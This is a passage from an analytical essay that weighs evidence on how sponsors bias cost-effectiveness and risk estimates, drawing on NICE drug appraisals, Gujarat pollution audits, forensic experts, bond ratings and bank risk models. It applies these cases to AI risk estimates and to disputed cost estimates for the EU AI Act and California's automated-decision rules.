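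Some published figures for the gap are far larger, mostly because they use a different measure. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) describes a review in which about 95% of 138 company-sponsored drug analyses were favourable, compared with 50% of those without company money. The favourable share was 1.9 times as high with company money, but the odds ratio is 19. Haslam and colleagues mention an earlier report that company ties made a favourable conclusion about a cancer drug's cost-effectiveness 40 times as likely. If that were a ratio of shares, at most 2.5% of the other studies could have been favourable, so it is almost certainly an odds ratio. In the statin review the odds ratio would be infinite, because no company-sponsored conclusion was unfavourable.

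### The same drug assessed twice

These studies all compare analyses of different products. Comparing two analyses of the same product is a stronger design, and the UK has produced many such pairs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to pay for. In its early appraisals, the manufacturer submitted a cost-effectiveness analysis and NICE paid a university group to prepare another. The manufacturer and the university group worked at the same time, often from the same clinical studies.

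In *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005) were able to compare the manufacturer's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) with the assessment group's in 27 of NICE's first 62 appraisals. The manufacturer's ICER was lower, and so more favourable, in 21, the same in two and higher in four. If each side had been equally likely to produce the lower figure, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

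Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, tried to find out where the difference arose. An ICER has four parts:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of comparator) / (benefit of new treatment − benefit of comparator)

The study compared manufacturers' estimates of costs and benefits with those of university groups in up to 32 appraisals. Manufacturers tended to make the rival treatment look less effective and their own drug look cheaper. Their estimates of the rival treatment's benefit were higher than the university groups' in only 7 of 29 cases, and their estimates of their own drug's cost were higher in only 9 of 32. Their estimates of their own drug's benefit were higher in 13 of 29 cases.

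Small changes of this kind have a large effect on the ICER because it is the difference in cost divided by the difference in QALYs. If a new drug costs $50,000 and yields 3 QALYs, while the old treatment costs $20,000 and yields 2, the ICER is $30,000 per QALY. If the new drug's cost is 5% lower, at $47,500, and the old treatment's benefit is 10% lower, at 1.8 QALYs, the ICER falls 24%, to $27,500 / 1.2, or about $22,900 per QALY.

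Chauhan and colleagues had also hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices or the risk that the disease gets worse. But the paired models had such different structures, and the reports left out details so often, that the researchers compared only the time horizons, which did not differ significantly. One of the three researchers worked at an institute partly funded by the drug industry's trade association, and the other two had worked for NICE or still did.

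NICE later introduced a cheaper process in which only the company submits a model and an outside academic group takes it apart. Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, studied 100 appraisals of this kind. In 93 of them the outside group had recalculated the ICER at least once, with a median of seven new analyses. Carroll and colleagues sorted the changes into four types:

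- Matters of judgment, where the company's assumption was not wrong but another was also reasonable, appeared in 89% of the 93 reports.
- A new base case, which put together the group's preferred assumptions, appeared in 48%.
- Corrections of clear errors appeared in 35%.
- Corrections of departures from NICE's rules or best practice, such as leaving out an important comparator, appeared in 18%.

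In one appraisal, the company valued a year at 0.88 of full health for disease-free patients and at 0.79 for patients whose disease was in remission after treatment. The outside group saw no reason for the difference and used the same value for both, which cut the drug's QALY gain by more than 10% and raised the ICER by about 11%. In another, the company assumed that patients on a rival drug needed heart checks more often than patients on its own. The group's clinical advisers doubted this, and assuming equal monitoring raised the ICER to about £51,000. Neither of the company's assumptions was a plain mistake, and such disputes were much more common than errors.

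NICE also limits how much there is to dispute. *NICE and Fair?*, a history of its methods, describes the "reference case" NICE introduced in 2004 as a blueprint for calculating the ICER. Companies may present other analyses, but they must justify them and keep them separate. Outsiders still can't repeat all the work. In *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis*, an account of an eye drug's appraisal, the reviewers describe changing several key assumptions in a model that remained commercially confidential.

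Reviews of cancer drugs show how large the corrections can be. Ball, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*, examined agency reviews of 36 uses of cancer drugs in three countries. At NICE, the average ICER rose from about $66,000 per QALY in the companies' estimates to $113,000 after review. At Canada's agency, it rose from about $110,000 to $201,000. The average estimated benefit fell by about 40% at both. The agencies had withheld some figures, so the averages before and after review cover slightly different sets of drugs.

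*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 Canadian reviews, in which the reviewers give a low and a high estimate instead of a single figure. The companies' ICERs averaged $134,000 per QALY, while the reviewers' low estimates averaged $166,000 and their high estimates $365,000. Only 19 of the companies' figures fell within the reviewers' range. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, 34% of the drug uses were good value by the companies' figures, 22% by the reviewers' low estimates and 5% by their high estimates.

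The two sides largely agreed on costs but disagreed on benefits. In 50 of the 73 reviews, reviewers objected that the time horizon was too long, and some models had patients with advanced cancers surviving for 30 or 40 years. A trial may follow patients for only a few years, so the modeller chooses the shape of the survival curve after that. Reviewers could easily shorten the horizon but found it harder to repair a model's structure, which they criticised in five cases and changed in two.

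These reviewers had their own incentives. Their job was to find faults, and a higher ICER strengthens a public payer's position in price negotiations. Saluja and colleagues reply that the Canadian reviewers were academics independent of both sides, and that different people reviewed different drugs, so they were unlikely to be consistently pessimistic. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' figure was right. NICE's committees, which see both sides' work, don't always side with the reviewers. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, reports in *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) that the committee's ICER was closer to the outside group's than to the company's in 55% of appraisals in 2023–24 and 70% in 2024–25.

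### How much of the gap the sponsor causes

The registry's 33% gap is an association. It would equal the effect of sponsorship only if companies and other sponsors had studied equally good products, which they probably did not.

Drugs made up 72% of the company-sponsored analyses and 36% of the others. Xie and Zhou adjusted for that difference, but they could not adjust for which drug was studied. Companies drop many weak products during development, before they reach an economic analysis, while academic analysts have more reason to study old treatments that may not be worth their cost. Company-sponsored ICERs would then be lower even if every analyst were neutral.

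Two findings suggest that better products don't fully explain why company-sponsored ICERs are lower. First, company-sponsored ICERs were 12% higher in trial-based analyses, where better products should also have made them lower. The confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 58% higher, which is compatible with a modest gap in the usual direction but not with one of 33%. Second, the NICE pairs are better evidence because they compare estimates for the same product, and the manufacturers' figures were still usually lower.

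Xie and Zhou could not check whether each analysis used a suitable comparator, because the registry does not record this. A company that compares its drug with an outdated treatment will get a low ICER even if its arithmetic is sound. Xie and Zhou list the missing information as a limitation. But when a sponsor picks a weak comparator to make its drug look good, that choice is part of the sponsorship effect, and adjusting for it would hide some of that effect.

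Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones, further complicates the comparison. About 70% of all published ICERs were below $50,000 and about 20% were above $100,000. Xie and Zhou take this as a sign that unfavourable analyses go unpublished, and add that the true sponsorship bias could be larger than the gap they found. The pattern may also arise because analysts prefer to study promising treatments.

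Whether the 33% gap overstates sponsors' influence on each calculation depends on whose analyses are missing. If companies don't publish their own unfavourable results, adding those results would raise the companies' average and narrow the gap. The 33% would then be an overstatement, although it would still describe the published analyses. If academics also fail to publish unfavourable results, adding theirs would widen the gap again. An experiment that changed only who pays could separate sponsors' influence from selective publication, and researchers have run one in environmental auditing.

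The direction of the sponsorship effect in medicine is therefore well supported, by the NICE pairs above all. Its size is much less certain.

### The size of a correction

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole 33% gap were bias. A company-sponsored ICER would then be 0.67 times what an analyst with another sponsor would have reported, so correcting it means dividing by 0.67, or multiplying by about 1.5. An ICER of $40,000 becomes about $60,000. (Adding 33% would give only $53,000.) The confidence interval for the gap puts the corrected figure between $54,000 and $67,000, so a treatment that met a $50,000 threshold before the correction would miss it across the whole range.

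If sponsors caused only half of the gap, the multiplier would be the square root of 1.5, or about 1.2, and the corrected ICER would be about $49,000, so the treatment would just pass. A decision can therefore depend on the share of the gap that sponsors cause, which cannot be determined from the registry data.

The correction is also based on an average. The same 33% would appear if half of the company-sponsored analyses had no bias and the other half came out 55% too low. Multiplying every company's figure by 1.5 would then make the unbiased half too high and leave the other half still too low. The multiplication is a reasonable stress test for a reader with no other information, but a reader who can open the model would do better to change its assumptions.

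The 1.5 multiplier has not been shown to apply to AI safety estimates. Even within medicine, the gap ranged from 61% for hormonal and metabolic diseases to nothing measurable for diseases of muscle and bone. Drug makers nearly always want a low ICER for their own product, whereas an AI developer may want a high or a low figure depending on the decision at stake. Medical models draw at least some of their inputs from trials, under rules like NICE's reference case. By contrast, Righetti's 90% range for the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker spans a factor of almost 90. An analyst could move an estimate several-fold inside that range without choosing an implausible input, so a sponsor's effect on AI estimates could be much larger than 1.5, or smaller if less money depends on each figure.

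The medical evidence is more useful as a guide to what to check. By analogy, the NICE pairs suggest that a reader of an AI estimate should check its assumptions about the comparator as carefully as those about the measure. The testing law's ICER, for example, was $10 billion per point because voluntary testing would already have removed 0.4 of the 0.5 points. If voluntary testing removed only 0.1 points at the same cost, the law would remove the other 0.4 for an extra $1 billion, or $2.5 billion per point. A philanthropy that supports the law and a trade association that opposes it could therefore make the same assumptions about mandatory testing and still produce cost-effectiveness estimates that differ fourfold.

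## Whether changing the payer changes the reported risk

The medical evidence can't fully separate a sponsor's influence from the choice of products to study. Studies of pollution audits, court experts, bond ratings and bank loans separate the two better, because they compare how assessors with different payers or incentives judge similar or identical cases.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who measures the factory's air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

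Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. A random half of the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually cost to take the measurements.
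- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges reported that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings met the standard, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%.

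The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's reports against the colleges' readings, found a difference in the same direction but had too few readings to be conclusive.

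Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower there (a standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. The average drop also depends on a few extreme plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

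The 80% fall in false compliance readings is therefore strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it does not measure the effect of changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts would do much less separately. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients without random assignment. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began, though something else may have changed then. There would be little reason to expect the same result from a pooled fund for AI evaluations that copied the payment rule but left out the checks.

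Duflo and colleagues also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They designed the reform, so they had a stake in the result, but they call the figures far from definitive.

### Court experts with the same files

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) isolated the payer's effect more cleanly in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

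The experts did not know that they were in an experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that they had attended a two-day training workshop in exchange for agreeing to do paid consulting for a state agency. Weeks later they met a real attorney, and all of them received the same four files.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Not every expert showed the bias, and it was clearer on the scale that leaves more to the scorer's judgment.

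Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had retained them. Their final ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those on the prosecution side did. A structured method for weighing competing explanations made no significant difference. The participants knew they were in a study and earned a voucher worth €5 or €7, so they had less reason to please a client than Murrie's experts did. The result still suggests that a reader of a sponsored AI estimate should check which evidence it leaves out, even if its headline figure looks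 neutral.

In real trials, experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Most (140) would work for either side or the court. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. Murrie's experiment removed this self-selection by assigning experts to sides at random, so the gap between opposing experts could well be larger in a real courtroom.

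### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay the rating agencies, but Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds (the borrowers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four years between the two switches as a natural experiment. They compared the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978:

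effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974)

Subtracting Moody's rating removes the effect of changes in overall bond risk, because those would have moved both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that would probably bring S&P higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating.

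Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that ratings rose but argues that the reason may be that issuers tell the agencies they hire things that investors don't know. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher later profits. The higher ratings may therefore have been more accurate. Both explanations could be true, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also rate them more leniently. Bonsall's default data provide evidence about accuracy, which the gap between two agencies' ratings cannot provide.

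Having investors pay for credit ratings again would not clearly help. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Investors also have positions to protect, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters working for investors lean towards the client's position, though less so if the rated company has sophisticated investors. By analogy, having a safety philanthropy pay for an AI risk estimate instead of a developer might replace one bias with another.

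### Banks that rate the same loan

A developer that reports on its own models instead of paying an outside analyst is much like a large bank under Basel II, a set of international rules from 2004. These rules let banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which saves it money.

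Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the estimates that different American and foreign banks gave US regulators for the same loan. Banks often share large loans, so several had to estimate the same borrower's probability of default at the same time. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

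Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk, with a capital ratio one percentage point lower associated with an estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. The median estimate was 0.7%. Differences between banks' estimates can substantially change how much capital they need. For a typical loan, cutting the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the required capital by about a sixth.

Capital was not randomly assigned, so Plosser and Santos considered other explanations. Incompetence would produce errors in both directions. Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, because low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio. Lasting differences in how relaxed banks are about risk would not explain why the same bank gave lower estimates when its own ratio was lower. The pattern was stronger for loans that took up more of a bank's portfolio and for loans to private companies, about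 which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained their interest rates less well, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they left out of their reported estimates.

The comparison shows which banks' estimates are low relative to other banks' estimates. If all 15 underestimated the risk, the median would be too low as well. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) partly addresses this problem with data on German loans. A working-paper version found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the default rates that followed. The underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. An earlier paper on the reform, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error for loans still under the old rules.

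Checks against outcomes can also mislead. Banks report a daily trading loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100, or about 0.6 times a quarter. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), the average bank exceeded its figure only 0.08 times a quarter from 2002 to 2006, or about once in three years, so an inspector would have judged the models too cautious. From 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis, the average was 1.64 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* found that banks exceeded their figures more often after losing capital, and that the figures were least informative when they mattered most.

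### Which conditions hold for AI

The audit, bond and bank results all show bias in the same direction, and the bias tends to be larger where the stakes are higher or the evidence leaves more room for judgment, as in the statin studies. AI risk estimates often have both features, which is a reason to expect sponsors to influence them. Whether the size of any effect carries over depends on how similar the settings are.

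The need for repeat business probably puts at least as much pressure on AI evaluators as it did on auditors in Gujarat. An auditor who lost one plant could find others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator who offends one may lose much of its work or access. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets may guard their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulators. An academic who writes a single report for a trade association may feel less pressure to win repeat business, though the association still chose the academic.

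Penalties for error were weak in two of the settings where researchers found bias. Gujarat could revoke auditors' licences for false reports but rarely acted on audits at all, and the bank rules set no specific penalty for a poor model. A buyer of AI evaluations could pay a bonus for accurate test scores, as in Gujarat. Tying an analyst's pay to the accuracy of a catastrophe forecast would be much harder, because years may pass without evidence of whether the forecast was right.

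AI also has fewer cases to compare. Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of plants, and Plosser and Santos had thousands of loans with several estimates each. Developers mostly assess their own models, so most models have no median estimate to compare with the developer's. Researchers could use the method from the bank study only where several organisations assess the same model or safeguard using the same definition of harm.

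The largest difference is that no one can measure the true risk from AI. Suppose a bank estimates that 1.5% of its 1,000 loans will default in a year and the true rate is 2.5%. It will expect 15 defaults and see about 25, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the loans default independently. Suppose a developer puts the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.1% and the true risk is 1%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 99% on the developer's figure and 90% on the true one, so ten years without one would be little evidence of which figure is right. At a risk of 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one epidemic.

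In practice, the estimate is even harder to check, because new models and safeguards will change the risk over those 300 years, and there is only one world in which to count epidemics. A warning may also lead people to prevent the harm, which then makes the estimate look exaggerated. The banks' trading losses show that a quiet period can make a model look better than it is, even when inspectors have data for every day.

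Other AI claims can be checked with something like the Gujarat repeat readings. The checks below are inferred from that experiment, and each would leave an important question open.

| Claim | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a dangerous-capability test | A second laboratory repeats the test on the same model | Whether the score predicts real harm |
| The share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks | Outsiders send a fresh random sample of requests | Methods that attackers invent later |
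| The staff hours that a rule requires | An inspector compares time records at randomly chosen companies | How much of the work companies would have done anyway |
| The annual probability of a catastrophe | None that would give an answer in time | Whether the estimate is even roughly right |

Checks of this kind can narrow a catastrophe estimate but can't confirm it. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, a controlled trial could help to estimate what share of trained people could make a virus with AI's help, but not how many people would try. A sponsor who wanted a particular answer would have more freedom to influence the estimate of how many would try, so an analyst can get every test score right and still reach a badly biased total.

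Murrie's design avoids the problem because researchers don't need to know the true risk. They could give 100 risk analysts the same evidence on the testing law and tell half that a developer was paying and half that a safety philanthropy was. With random assignment, the difference between the two groups' average estimates would be a direct estimate of the sponsorship effect for that question.

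## Comparing estimates of what AI rules cost

No one has yet run Murrie's experiment on analysts of AI rules. But supporters and opponents of some rules have published rival estimates of what those rules would cost. Such estimates consist mostly of hours, wages and numbers of companies, which an outsider can recalculate. Most have the same structure:

total cost = number of systems or companies covered × (cost of complying − what each would have spent anyway)

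Two cost estimates are comparable only if they cover the same version of the rule, the same years and the same companies, and subtract the same existing spending. In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, estimates differ thirteenfold because they differ in coverage and in how much existing spending they subtract.

### From €31 billion to €2.4 billion

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who enters a university. Providers of these systems would have to train them on suitable data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust.

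The Commission hired the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based their estimate on a hypothetical average system that costs €170,000 to develop. They calculated that the tasks created by the five requirements would take about 343 hours, which at €32 an hour comes to €10,977. Adding a fifth of a staff post (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and extra data (€500) gave €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. They then divided forecasts of AI spending by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, and multiplied that number by €29,277.

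Mueller used this study to estimate a five-year cost of €31 billion in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, which had ties to large technology companies. Two months later, CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), suggesting that the Center had applied the 17% to the higher of the study's two forecasts of AI spending. The figures are consistent with this, since that forecast puts EU spending on AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

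| Step | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% overhead on all AI spending | €31.3 billion |
| Subtract what companies already do | €24.2 billion |
| Count only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| Add outside checks before sale | €4.4 billion |

Renda and colleagues assumed that companies in the IT sector already did half of the work and that other sectors, which handle less data, did less but would catch up. The subtraction for existing practice therefore rises from an average of 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. They also assumed the 10% share for coverage, and admit that "the actual proportion is unknown". Coverage changes the five-year total by a factor of ten, compared with 1.3 for existing practice, so it is the more important input to check.

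Mueller defended the estimate on that point, telling Tech Monitor that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy, that the Commission's 10% figure was arbitrary, and that regulators could extend the list. The Commission answered that the law would not treat every AI application in a listed sector as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that in education, for example, only systems for assessing students or deciding admissions would qualify.

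Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, added that the law defined AI so broadly that it would cover ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet macro that checks whether a child lives in a school's catchment area. The law might therefore have covered many more systems than the spending forecasts include. But Renda and colleagues' €29,277 estimate was for a €170,000 system, so it is a poor guide to what a school would spend to make a macro comply.

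The Center was right that nobody had measured the 10%, but its own 35% doesn't produce €31 billion. Applied to the study's figures, with nothing subtracted for existing practice, 35% gives €11 billion, or €18 billion with outside checks. The total reaches €31 billion only if all AI spending falls under the high-risk rules.

The two sides also disagreed about existing practice. The Commission argued that companies have to make their systems accurate anyway in order to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, there was less need for the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. An analyst can account for both arguments by measuring costs and benefits against the same baseline, which here is what companies already do. Excluding the costs of existing practice while crediting the law with its benefits would make any rule look better than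 it is.

Some of the study's other inputs probably make its total too low. Most experts at the study's workshop said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the rate for both the tasks and the staff post raises the cost per system by about 80%, to €53,000. Renda and colleagues also describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but each year they apply it only to the systems that year's spending would buy. If a system built in 2021 still incurred the cost in 2025, the later totals would be too low. The choice of spending forecast has the opposite effect, since the lower forecast cuts the €31.3 billion estimate to €13.6 billion.

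In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or 4% to 5% of development cost, compared with its contractors' estimate of 17%. For 2025 alone, the Center estimated a cost of more than €10 billion, Renda and colleagues estimated €1.5 billion including outside checks, and the Commission estimated €200 million to €600 million.

Part of this second gap comes from whose costs are counted. The Commission assigned the cost of human oversight, €5,000 to €8,000 a year, to the companies that use AI systems and left it out of the total. It also expected most providers of high-risk systems to check their own work, as the proposal allowed, whereas Renda and colleagues had assumed outside checks for all of them. These choices are defensible, and they lower the Commission's total.

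Each party's headline figure suited its position, although the Center and the Commission had started from the same CEPS study. CEPS was not neutral either. Its project page, *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the work under a framework contract with the Commission's digital department, which can bring repeat business. CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably argue for higher or lower costs. Two outsiders, Haataja and Bryson, examined both sides' figures in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They criticised the Commission's own analysis and commented on the Center's, though they describe the Center as a lobbyist.

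### The €400,000 small company

The Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), also said that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. Most of this would pay for a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. Setting one up and getting a first product approved would cost up to €330,050, and running it for a year would cost another €71,400, for a total of €401,450.

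CEPS objected that its original numbers were different and guessed that the Center had added two figures together. But Renda and colleagues give that total as the top of a range for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. The Center quoted a real total but applied it to the wrong companies. According to Tech Monitor, the Center's report defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees, and the study has separate figures for a company of that size.

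| Company with one high-risk product, first year | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100 employees, no quality management system | €264,400–€401,450 |
| 50 employees, no quality management system | €216,000–€319,000 |
| 50 employees, system already in place | €159,000–€202,000 |
| Commission's impact assessment, any small company | €9,000–€14,500 |

The word "deploying" is another mistake. Providers of high-risk AI systems had to have a quality management system, so a company that only bought and used a high-risk system would not pay for one. A provider's costs also drop after the first year. Running the quality management system costs €71,400 a year, and documents and outside review for a second product would add €13,000 to €37,500.

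The study's figures have a narrow basis. They come from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who drew on his experience with medical devices. Six of 11 workshop participants judged them the most realistic estimates.

The Commission's figure is so much lower because it leaves out the quality management system. Commission staff, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, said including it would be "misleading", since most companies making AI systems already had one. Barczentewicz and Mueller replied that the Commission was considering only established companies, and that new ones would have to build a system from nothing. The Commission is probably right about medical device makers, but the Center is probably closer for a start-up selling recruitment software.

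The average cost therefore depends on how many affected companies lack a quality management system. If one in five 50-person companies had none, and the Commission's figure were right for the rest, the average first-year cost would be about €63,000, which is not close to either side's headline figure.

### Later uses of the 2021 figures

News coverage soon converted the €31 billion to dollars, as in ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). Almost five years later, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) still used the figure in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argued for moving machinery and medical devices out of the Act's strictest regime. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association.

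The article never explains the €31 billion in its headline. Its text puts the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year, citing a DIGITALEUROPE briefing. The 2021 study's estimate for the whole world in 2025, with 10% of systems covered, was also €3.3 billion. Its comparable estimate for the EU was €726 million. The match doesn't prove where the article's number came from, but anyone using it should check whether it covers only Europe.

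The article also says that a company with 50 workers would pay between €320,000 and €600,000 at the start, and cites the 2021 study for the lower figure. In the study, €319,000 is the top of the range for a company of that size that has no quality management system. Many makers of machinery and medical devices probably have one, since they already follow strict safety rules, as Bonefeld-Dahl stresses. The study's range for companies with such a system is €159,000 to €202,000.

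The European Commission reused its 2021 figures in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make EU digital laws cheaper to follow. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, almost all of it from two items.

The larger item is an estimated €223 million saving from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission multiplied 222,750 companies by €1,000 each. It had little evidence for the €1,000, which it calls an upper estimate, and it notes that companies train staff without a legal duty.

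The other item, €68 million to €204 million, comes from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready. The Commission took its 2021 total of €200 million to €600 million a year and assumed that complying without standards would cost 34% more. The 34% comes from a survey of companies, 40% of which gave no figure. Counting those companies as expecting no increase gives an average of 34%, while leaving them out gives about 57% and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The Commission also lists the saving as annual, although it would end once the standards existed.

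In 2021 the Commission was defending a new law, so a low cost estimate helped its case. By 2025 it was defending cuts, and a high estimate of the savings would have helped. Yet it still started from its low 2021 total. Using the €1.5 billion that Renda and colleagues estimated for 2025 would have produced a saving of almost €500 million from the delay alone. This counts against the idea that the Commission always picks whichever number suits it.

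### Hours, wages and coverage in California

The estimated cost of California's privacy rules grew when an analyst changed several inputs in the same direction. The rules require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. They also require businesses that use automated systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, to inform consumers and let them opt out. The state commissioned a cost estimate from economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University. Rinehart (2025) recalculated it in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

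The economists estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours. At $56.40 an hour, the simple average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, it would cost each business $6,768. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to comply, so they averaged three cases, 25%, 50% and 100%. The resulting estimate of the total cost was $207 million in the first year.

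Rinehart objected to the averaging and argued that the top figure should include every business. He also used contractors' rates, because many small businesses would have to hire outsiders. For the decision rules, he used 360 hours, the top of the economists' range of 240 to 360, whereas their total corresponds to 300. The results below use his inputs.

| First-year cost | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
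|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | $207 million | $835 million |
| All 52,326 businesses, official wages | $354 million | $1.7 billion |
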